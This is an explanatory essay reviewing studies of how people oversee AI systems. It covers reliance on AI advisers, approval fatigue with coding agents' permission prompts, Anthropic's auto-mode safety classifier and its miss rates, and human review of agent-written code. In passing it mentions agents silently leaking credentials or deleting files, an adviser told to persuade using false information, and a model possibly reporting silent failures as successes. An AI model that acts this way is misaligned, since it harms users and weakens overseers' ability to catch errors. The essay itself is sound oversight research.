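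Neither rare errors nor a long run of successes can explain this result. Some AI mistakes are hard to recognise, so restoring an overseer's vigilance would not be enough to catch them. False alarms also matter. If only 20 of 1,000 assertions were wrong, the same programmers would, at these rates, catch about 10 of the 20 but also reject about 255 of the 980 correct ones, so only about one rejection in 27 would be justified. In practice, they would probably soon become more reluctant to reject anything, which is one of the causes of the low-prevalence effect in visual search.

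### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied how often the AI was right. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. They knew what accuracy to expect, and they got feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the 32 that counted.

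Dell'Acqua explains the expected effect with a model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI or pay a cost to study the application properly. In a simplified version, the recruiter studies it when:

chance that the AI is wrong > cost of studying the application

Suppose the effort of studying an application carefully equals 0.2 of the value of a correct decision. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, its chance of error is 0.15, which is below 0.2, so the recruiter follows it. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, its chance of error is 0.25, so the recruiter studies the application. If careful study always gives the right answer, as the model assumes, the recruiter with the worse AI makes more accurate decisions, even though the recruiter with the better AI is acting sensibly by following it.

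The recruiters relied more on the better AI. They followed the 85 per cent AI about 74 per cent of the time and the 75 per cent AI about 53 per cent of the time. They also spent about 19 seconds on each application with the better AI and 30 seconds with the worse one, compared with 20 seconds for recruiters working alone. But the number of sections they opened in each application did not differ significantly, so it is unclear what they did with the extra time.

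The effect on recruiters' decisions is less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right about 72 per cent of the time alone, 74 per cent with the better AI and 75 per cent with the worse one. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant. The worse AI's advantage appears on a second measure, which gives more credit for confident correct decisions and more blame for confident mistakes, but it is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Because that measure combines accuracy with confidence, it cannot show that recruiters found more of the AI's errors.

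The published averages allow a rough estimate of errors found. In 100 applications, the better AI was right about 85 times, and recruiters overruled it about 26 times. If they were right to overrule it *x* times, their total number of correct decisions was:

85 − (26 − *x*) + *x* = 59 + 2*x*

Setting this equal to 74 gives an *x* of about 8, so recruiters corrected about 8 of the better AI's 15 errors and overruled it about 18 times when it was right. By the same calculation, they corrected about 24 of the worse AI's 25 errors and overruled about 23 of its good recommendations. Catching 24 of 25 errors seems too good for people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own, so the averages probably do not fit together exactly. Still, they suggest that recruiters both found more errors and rejected more good advice when the AI was worse.

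Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI would have done best by always following it, which would have made them right 85 per cent of the time. He also notes that one group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read "well" and "some". This wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy did. The experiment varied how often the AI erred but not how predictable its errors were.

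### Advice with and without feedback

Those recruiters had been told the AI's accuracy, but chatbot users usually have to work it out themselves, which is difficult without feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

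In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, they adopted the adviser's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so they relied on the adviser about as much after four wrong answers in a row as when it had always been right.

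The students had felt unsure about those final questions. A third experiment used questions that students had answered correctly and with high confidence, and randomly assigned the students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent of students to abandon their correct answer, compared with 21 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

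Students' confidence also rose without any gain in accuracy. In the first experiment, their average confidence on the final question rose from 21 to 76 per cent after the conversation, while the share of correct answers fell from 51 to 47 per cent. Students' stated trust in an adviser did not always match how often they followed it. In the experiment without feedback, they said the adviser that was always right had made fewer mistakes than the others, yet they followed all three about equally often.

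The adviser that was right half the time is the closest to a slot machine. Students who received feedback became less willing to follow it over the first four questions. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time on the first question and 54 per cent on the fourth. If unpredictable successes strengthened reliance, this share should have risen. However, some of the fall would be expected with any adviser that is often wrong, so it is weak evidence about the effect of unpredictability itself.

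The students also had few ways to check. The researchers told them not to look anything up, and the adviser had instructions to persuade them, with false information if necessary. A writer with a library catalogue and an ordinary assistant can check more easily. But feedback on prose is often slow or absent, because a misleading summary does not crash the way faulty code can. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it", but the user recognized the error only because they discovered that the article did not exist.

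Some evidence suggests that people can tell good advice from bad, though imperfectly. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. People's standards may also slip when they check longer texts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated answers from several AI models over three rounds and became more willing to accept speculative content as "good enough". Growing trust may not have been the cause, because the assessment forms changed between rounds and people may have grown tired.

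### Whether people give up on AI that errs

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms are better than the alternative. If this tendency, called algorithm aversion, applied strongly to AI assistants, irregular failures would lead people to avoid them rather than keep prompting.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five, then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best to bid exactly what the chance was worth. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, so people used the tool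 less as it made more errors but did not abandon it.

If participants expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, using it was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They therefore undervalued the best tool the most, while their bids for the worst were close to its value. Going from one error to five cut the tool's value by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6. This is a weak reaction to errors, although participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

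The students who talked to an AI adviser also reacted less harshly than the early research would suggest. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, and students followed the AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and the human advisers 65 per cent. Students reasonably relied less on an AI adviser when they could see that it was often wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public rejected correct AI advice 45 per cent of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy 44 per cent. The paper counts this as algorithm aversion, but people can also reject correct advice simply because they are confident in their own answer, without ever having seen the AI make a mistake.

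People may also be more tolerant of an assistant's errors when they can change its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes letting users adjust an algorithm's predictions as one remedy for aversion, partly because they feel able to correct its errors. Users of a coding or writing assistant can nearly always edit what it produces. A developer who receives a function with one bad line can fix the line and keep the rest, so they have less reason to give up on the assistant.

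### The order of errors and their predictability

None of these experiments held average accuracy fixed and varied only how predictable the errors were. The closest, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), held accuracy fixed and varied the order of errors. In its first experiment, 359 people looked at 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The box was right in 60 per cent of the photographs for everyone. Most errors came in the first half for one group and in the second half for another, while the third group saw them evenly spread.

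The order of the AI's errors made little difference. When the photograph was hard and the AI's box was wrong, people's final boxes overlapped the AI's by 19 per cent if most errors came early and by 24 per cent in the other two groups. This suggests that early errors made people slightly less inclined to accept later ones. How well people placed the boxes also changed little. The three groups rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, at 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 out of 7, and the researchers detected no effect of order on trust.

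A second experiment, with 354 people, simulated a software update. In the first session, the AI was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants then heard that it had been updated, and in the second session it was right 60 per cent of the time for everyone. The three groups agreed with the AI about equally often in that session. People may have judged it afresh because they knew about the update, but users of AI assistants often don't know when one has been updated.

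These results do not necessarily conflict with the 1993 gauge experiment, in which people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing. Participants in that experiment could neglect the gauges while they did other tasks, whereas here every photograph required a response, so people could not stop looking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, checking the agent's work beyond the required tests was optional, as it often is for developers. But everyone saw the same mix of correct code, silent defects and visible failures, so the experiment could not show whether a different mix would change how much people check.

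Anthis and colleagues propose varying how easily people can learn an AI's pattern of errors, and their diagram tool could be adapted to test this. Two groups could each watch the tool fail on three out of ten diagrams. For one group, it would fail only on diagrams with a fork, and for the other it would fail at random. Bids would show how predictability affects reliance. Measuring its effect on checking would also require giving participants finished diagrams, some with errors that were not obvious, and letting them accept the diagrams without looking.

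## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one by one

In action approval, the overseer allows or refuses each step an agent proposes. This was the default in Claude Code until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent asked before it ran a command or modified a file. Suppose the gym developer's agent is tidying up the billing system. Its first 59 requests, such as to edit a file, run the tests or install a package, are harmless. The sixtieth is to run a command that would delete the folder holding the gym's payment records.

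Approving an agent's actions one by one resembles a vigilance task, because harmful requests are rare and come without warning. But unlike a person watching gauges, who can miss a fault by looking away, the developer has to respond to every request because the agent waits for an answer. The developer can still respond without reading the request.

Even reading an approval prompt carefully may not reveal what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, linked 31 of them to approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and even an alert developer can't know what that is without opening the file.

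### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused.

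Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Testers had approved 800 of those and refused the other 137. They refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed and 15 per cent of those it blocked, which suggests that some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

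The sample is large enough to leave little doubt that these testers rarely refused. It is less clear how well they could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, because Anthropic does not report how often they refused the harmless ones. A tester could have caught every dangerous command by refusing everything, but would have finished no work. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment.

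The testers also had little to lose, because a deleted file in a test environment would have done them almost no harm. By the cost rule for checking, reading the requests was hardly worth their time. Testers who wanted to finish quickly could sensibly approve everything, so their approvals do not prove complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

The gym developer has much more at stake. Suppose that reading a request takes five seconds and gives a 50 per cent chance of recognising a destructive command, which would cost a day's work, or 28,800 seconds. Reading breaks even at the following chance, *p*, that a request is destructive:

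*p* = 5 ÷ (0.5 × 28,800) = 0.00035

If more than about one in 2,900 requests is for a destructive command, the developer should read every request, however tedious that becomes.

On the other hand, participants knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. If so, developers at their own desks would do even worse.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was deciding whether to make the classifier its default and announced the change in the same article. It had also designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so the test commands were probably the kind the classifier handles best. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

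### Whether the testers became less careful

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which is some evidence that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

This looks like approval fatigue, but that depends on how the dangerous request's position was set. If the researchers chose it at random for each tester, the early and late groups should have been alike at the start, and the extra requests would explain the difference. Anthropic says only that the substitution came partway through each session. If the number of earlier requests depended on how each tester worked, the late group may have included more testers who approve without reading, because they get through more requests in an hour than those who read them all.

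A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful testers always refuse 25 per cent of dangerous commands and hasty ones always refuse 5 per cent. If careful testers make up 60 per cent of the early group, its refusal rate is:

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17

If only hasty testers reach 50 requests, the late group's rate is 5 per cent. These are the rates Anthropic found, yet nobody in the example has become less careful. The real difference could come from fatigue, the mix of testers, or both, so calling it an association is safer until Anthropic publishes how it set the position.

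Fatigue would explain few of the missed commands even if it caused the whole decline. If the refusal rate had stayed at its early level of 17 per cent, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Most of the failure was therefore present near the start of the session. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving from other software, some may not have cared what happened in a test environment, and others may not have understood the command. Asking a separate group of rested testers to judge the same commands one at a time would show how many people could recognise the danger when they were looking for it.

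### When many requests go too far

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants received excessive requests much more often. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel arrangements. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described on screen in plain language. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went further, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

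One group of 34 people approved or refused each action individually. They allowed 96 of 238 excessive actions (40.3 per cent) and about 94 per cent of the necessary ones, so they were clearly not just clicking "allow". Their decisions varied a lot with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

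Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted any action that the assigned tasks did not call for as excessive, whether or not the participant wanted it. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have welcomed the suggestion. Anthropic's testers are less likely to have welcomed a clearly dangerous command.

Excessive actions made up 39 per cent of the requests in Yan's first group. Anthropic's testers who had passed 50 requests had seen dangerous commands in less than 2 per cent of them, and they approved about 95 per cent of those commands. The low-prevalence effect predicts a difference in this direction, since people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. But the two studies also differ in almost every other way. Anthropic's testers had to interpret technical commands, and the approvals interrupted their coding work. Yan's participants read plain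 descriptions of everyday actions, had only 18 decisions to make and had no task besides supervising the assistant.

A comparison within Yan's study is more informative, because recruitment initially assigned people to groups at random. In a second group of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions itself and passed the other ten actions, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. This raised the excessive share of requests from 39 to 70 per cent. If the rarity of excessive requests had been the main problem, this group should have refused them more often, but it allowed 142 of 308, or 46.1 per cent. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the higher share. Excessive requests were also common in both groups, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when only one request in 50 is harmful.

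The third group, of 35 people, set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could allow each kind, forbid it or have the assistant ask first. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 (66.8 per cent) of the 199 excessive actions the assistant asked them about. Yan cannot tell why they approved so many, and they saw only the actions that needed their approval under their own rules. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection their approvals provide.

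Missing information can also lead people to approve harmful requests when such requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asked to send the auditor the file report.csv. This request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

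The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Another 20 saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and they approved 39 of 120. Their approvals of legitimate requests fell only slightly, from 110 to 105 of 120, so the improvement did not come mainly from refusing requests indiscriminately. The extra information slowed the median decision from 16 seconds to 39.

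| Group | Harmful or excessive share of requests | Share of those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in a session | One request per session | About 83% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | Under 2% | About 95% |
| Yan, person decides every action | 39% | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 55% |
| Yan, model screens actions first | 70% | 46% |

Approvals were far more common in the group where harmful requests were rare than in any of the other three groups, but across those three, approvals did not fall as harmful requests became more frequent. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experiment would have to give similar people the same requests and vary only how many were harmful.

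### Habituation to warnings

Computer security researchers have already run the kind of experiment that Anthropic's report leaves in doubt, controlling how many times people see a message. They study habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated.

In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people recruited online spent several minutes repeatedly dismissing the same dialog box. A line of text counted the boxes they had dismissed, and only the "yes" button worked. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. With an ordinary box, only 14 per cent did so the first time the instruction appeared. When people had to retype the line before they could press "yes", nearly three-quarters pressed "no". Most people could evidently follow the instruction once they had read it.

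Everyone in that experiment had already seen many boxes, so its results could not show how much repetition had contributed. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by the same researchers, added groups that had seen only a few boxes and found that the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetitions increased. This is good evidence that repetition itself makes people overlook a change, at least in a dull task with no real danger.

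Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, suspected that people ignored these boxes partly because there was no penalty for doing so. They repeated the experiment and then ran a version in which people earned a small bonus for following the box's instructions and lost all of it if they ignored one. Across 1,236 participants, people habituated whether or not money was at stake, but they made fewer mistakes when they could lose money. Anthropic's testers would probably have refused more often if their own files had been at risk. Busse and colleagues' participants also became more careful after a first loss, but only briefly. A visible failure may have had a similarly short-lived effect on alertness in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks.

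Harmless messages can also weaken people's response to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notification reported their progress, and they had to click "continue". The researchers replaced either the first or the fifteenth notification, chosen at random, with a security warning or an unfamiliar image.

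One of the warnings asked for permission to use the person's location and looked very similar to the notifications. Going by the published odds, about 25 per cent of people accepted it when it came first and 46 per cent when it came fifteenth. The increase in acceptance was smaller and less certain for a second warning, which looked fairly similar to the notifications, and there was no increase for two warnings that looked quite different. An agent's dangerous requests normally appear in the same box, with the same buttons, as its harmless ones, so the effect should be as strong for them as for any warning.

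The unfamiliar image, a yellow duck, tested for tiredness. People responded to it no faster when it appeared fifteenth than when it appeared first, so a general decline in attention is unlikely to explain the results. The name "approval fatigue" may therefore be slightly misleading, because people can stop reading requests without being tired. However, the task lasted only about five minutes, and a day of approving commands could also tire people.

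*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how the effect developed over three weeks in more ordinary conditions, as 102 students installed apps on their own phones each weekday. The students knew to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. At first they rejected 87 per cent of these apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 per cent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76 per cent. The students were randomly assigned to these groups, so at least part of the first group's decline came from seeing the same design repeatedly.

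About 37 per cent of the warnings in that experiment were for apps the students should have rejected, close to the share of excessive requests in Yan's first group. Habituation can therefore set in even when dangerous requests are common, so an agent that made them more often would not necessarily keep its overseer alert. Students partly regained their caution after a day or more without warnings. If approvals follow the same pattern, the gym developer would read requests more carefully on Monday morning than late on Friday.

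### Why harmless requests resemble steady success

Approval requests are a poor match for the variable-ratio schedule in the slot-machine claim. Each time the developer allows a harmless command, the agent continues working, so 50 approvals bring 50 rewards, which is continuous reinforcement. A gambler whose machine pays out on one play in ten would win about five times in 50 plays. Even approving a harmful command can feel like a success if the damage isn't visible and the agent continues working.

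Learning theory predicts that attention will fade under these conditions. In the simple form of Pearce and Hall's rule, it falls to zero once every outcome is an expected success. Attention would stay above zero if some requests caused trouble unpredictably.

If Holland was right that finding a signal rewards the act of looking, reading a request is rewarded only when the request turns out to be harmful. Anthropic's testers each saw one planted danger, so their reading had probably gone unrewarded until then. After 50 harmless requests, the habit of reading them would have nearly disappeared. An occasional harmful request might have maintained it.

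An agent's finished work can succeed only some of the time even when every action it asks to take is harmless. It might ask for 40 harmless permissions and deliver a program that crashes, then ask for another 40 and deliver one that works. The irregular results could keep the developer prompting, while the unbroken run of harmless requests could lead them to read each one less carefully. An observer might attribute both behaviours to the intermittent success, although it would have caused only the continued prompting.

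Intermittent success could also make people impatient to see the result, which every approval request delays. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The approval experiments cannot show whether this impatience makes people approve faster, because they did not compare people using reliable agents with people using agents that succeeded only some of the time.

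## Usage records and surveys of developers

The paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment had little at stake. Usage records cover developers working on their own projects, often for months, but nobody plants errors in that work to see which ones the developers miss.

The most detailed public records come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

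### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a change in how developers supervise the agent, though it looks like a decline in checking because a developer who has turned approvals off no longer has to consider each command before it runs. In its account, new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The gym developer, for example, might watch the agent's output and stop it when it starts rewriting the membership database.

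The reasons for interrupting only partly fit this account. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic does not break down the causes by user experience, so it is unclear whether the extra interruptions by experienced users were corrections.

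Automatic approval could also raise the interruption rate by itself. A developer who approves each action can object by refusing one, but with approvals off, the only way to object is to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt 1 per cent of turns with approvals on and 21 per cent with approvals off. If 20 per cent of turns have approvals off, the overall rate is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 per cent

If 40 per cent do, it is:

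0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 per cent

The example uses Anthropic's figures, and nobody in it becomes more or less watchful. A 21-fold difference between the two modes seems unrealistically large, so the switch probably explains only part of the increase.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions. The comparison therefore can't show how much any one person's habits changed.

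Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because they were less vigilant or because there were fewer failures to catch. Anthropic doesn't report the actual success rates, which would show how much failures fell. If the success rate rose from 30 to 60 per cent, failures fell by 43 per cent, about as much as interventions did. If it rose from 10 to 20 per cent, failures fell by only 11 per cent, and the staff intervened much less often per failure. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge success, and Claude might count a silent failure, such as the gym's billing error, as a success.

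### What an approval rate can measure

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, the figure Anthropic gave was 97 per cent, which it took as a sign that many people were approving by reflex. But an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. The share of requests that a user refuses is:

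*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

Here *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful requests the user refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless ones the user refuses. Three very different users could each approve 970 of 1,000 requests:

| Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
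| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

Vigilance, *d*, can be estimated from the approval rate only if *h* and *f* are known. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the researchers could estimate *d* because they had planted the dangerous command.

The rise in approvals from 93 to 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret. It means that refusals more than halved, which could reflect approval fatigue, but newer models may also have made fewer objectionable requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and requests.

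We don't know how often an agent's requests are harmful in ordinary work. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's classifier blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions. However, in Anthropic's earlier tests on its employees' work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶). The Gusto figure could therefore reflect frequent harmful requests or almost none.

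Public reports of damage can't provide a rate either, but they do show whether and when people notice it. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that made this clear, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm immediately, 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, which typically involved agents silently leaking passwords or other credentials. People can't report damage they haven't noticed, so unnoticed harm is probably more common than these figures suggest.

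According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. This is good evidence that they don't just approve everything, but it doesn't measure how well they catch bad plans, since a user might reject a sound plan in favour of a different approach.

Many people avoid approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the computer). About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and in June 2026 that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such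 as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

Someone who turns approvals off has decided to check less before actions run, which is different from gradually losing attention. Sessions with approvals off also barely affect the approval rate, because they produce few or no approval requests.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether developers' beliefs about AI matched its effect on their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list tasks they needed to do on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each of 246 tasks. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time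 by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when it was allowed.

A task that took an hour without AI would therefore take about 71 minutes with it. A developer who believed AI had saved 20 per cent would estimate that the same task took 89 minutes without it. The developers made this large error even though they had recorded their own time on each task.

Intermittent success does not seem to have caused the error, because the developers' estimates became slightly less optimistic, not more, as they used the tools. Economists and machine-learning experts who hadn't done the tasks were even more optimistic than the developers, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 per cent. However, most of the developers had used AI before the trial, so earlier successes could have shaped their first predictions.

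The trial also matches the pattern of rewards in the slot-machine claim more closely than most studies do. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the outputs from Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used, so most attempts failed. They still used AI in about 84 per cent of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, although they were free to work without it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without it.

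But these developers kept checking. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and in recordings of tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Evidently, people can keep using an AI that often fails and still check its work carefully. The developers were experts who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects had strict standards, so people with less knowledge or looser rules might check less.

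Some developers said that the work took less effort with AI, which would be a reason to keep using it even if it saved no time. This reward would not depend on unpredictable success.

The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, so its slowdown does not describe current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It estimates that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers (95 per cent confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

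METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of how much developers wanted to use AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It still ran the experiment, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem by reporting that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused.

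METR attributes most of developers' reluctance to give up AI to the time they expected to save, though such reluctance could also be a sign of compulsion. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Even without a compulsion, anyone might decline to do those tasks by hand for $50 an hour.

Developers also seem to have some idea of where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 6 per cent across all tasks, but 12 per cent on those where developers had predicted that AI would help substantially. This would make AI's successes more predictable than rewards on a variable-ratio schedule, although the reanalysis shares the problems of METR's data.

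Some of METR's participants worked on other tasks while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to measure. In the 1993 gauge experiments, people missed many more failures when they had other tasks to do. As agents work for longer without help, multitasking may affect oversight more than the pattern of successes does.

### Who reviews an agent's changes

Software projects often keep a public record of part of their checking. A developer or agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and people can comment on it before someone merges it into the project or rejects it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent. Other agents were the only reviewers for another 23 per cent, and people helped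 review the remaining 16 per cent.

In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed the two at similar rates, taking part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' and 30.8 per cent of the humans'. Subtracting these projects from the full sample leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests, of which people took part in reviewing only about 10 per cent. The low overall figure therefore comes mostly from the other projects, which may review little code, whoever writes it.

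About 26 per cent of human reviewers' comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading carefully or after only glancing at an error message.

The records also omit checking that leaves no comment. If the gym developer reads the billing function carefully, tests it with a refund and merges it without commenting, the code counts as unreviewed. The same code would count as reviewed by a human if a colleague wrote "looks good" without opening the file.

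Evidence on whether developers review agent-written code less carefully over time is mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. This suggests that projects became more careful as agents became more common. But the paper also cites research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes over time and commented less.

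Both trends could be real, since a project might start requiring a human review of every change while its reviewers put less effort into each one. Reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code improved, so fewer comments do not necessarily mean people were missing more errors.

The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For about 40 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues show that agent-written changes appear to get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as the author. For oversight, the developer is partly a reviewer and partly an author, because they can catch coding mistakes, but if they forgot to mention refunds in their instructions, they may also forget to check for them.

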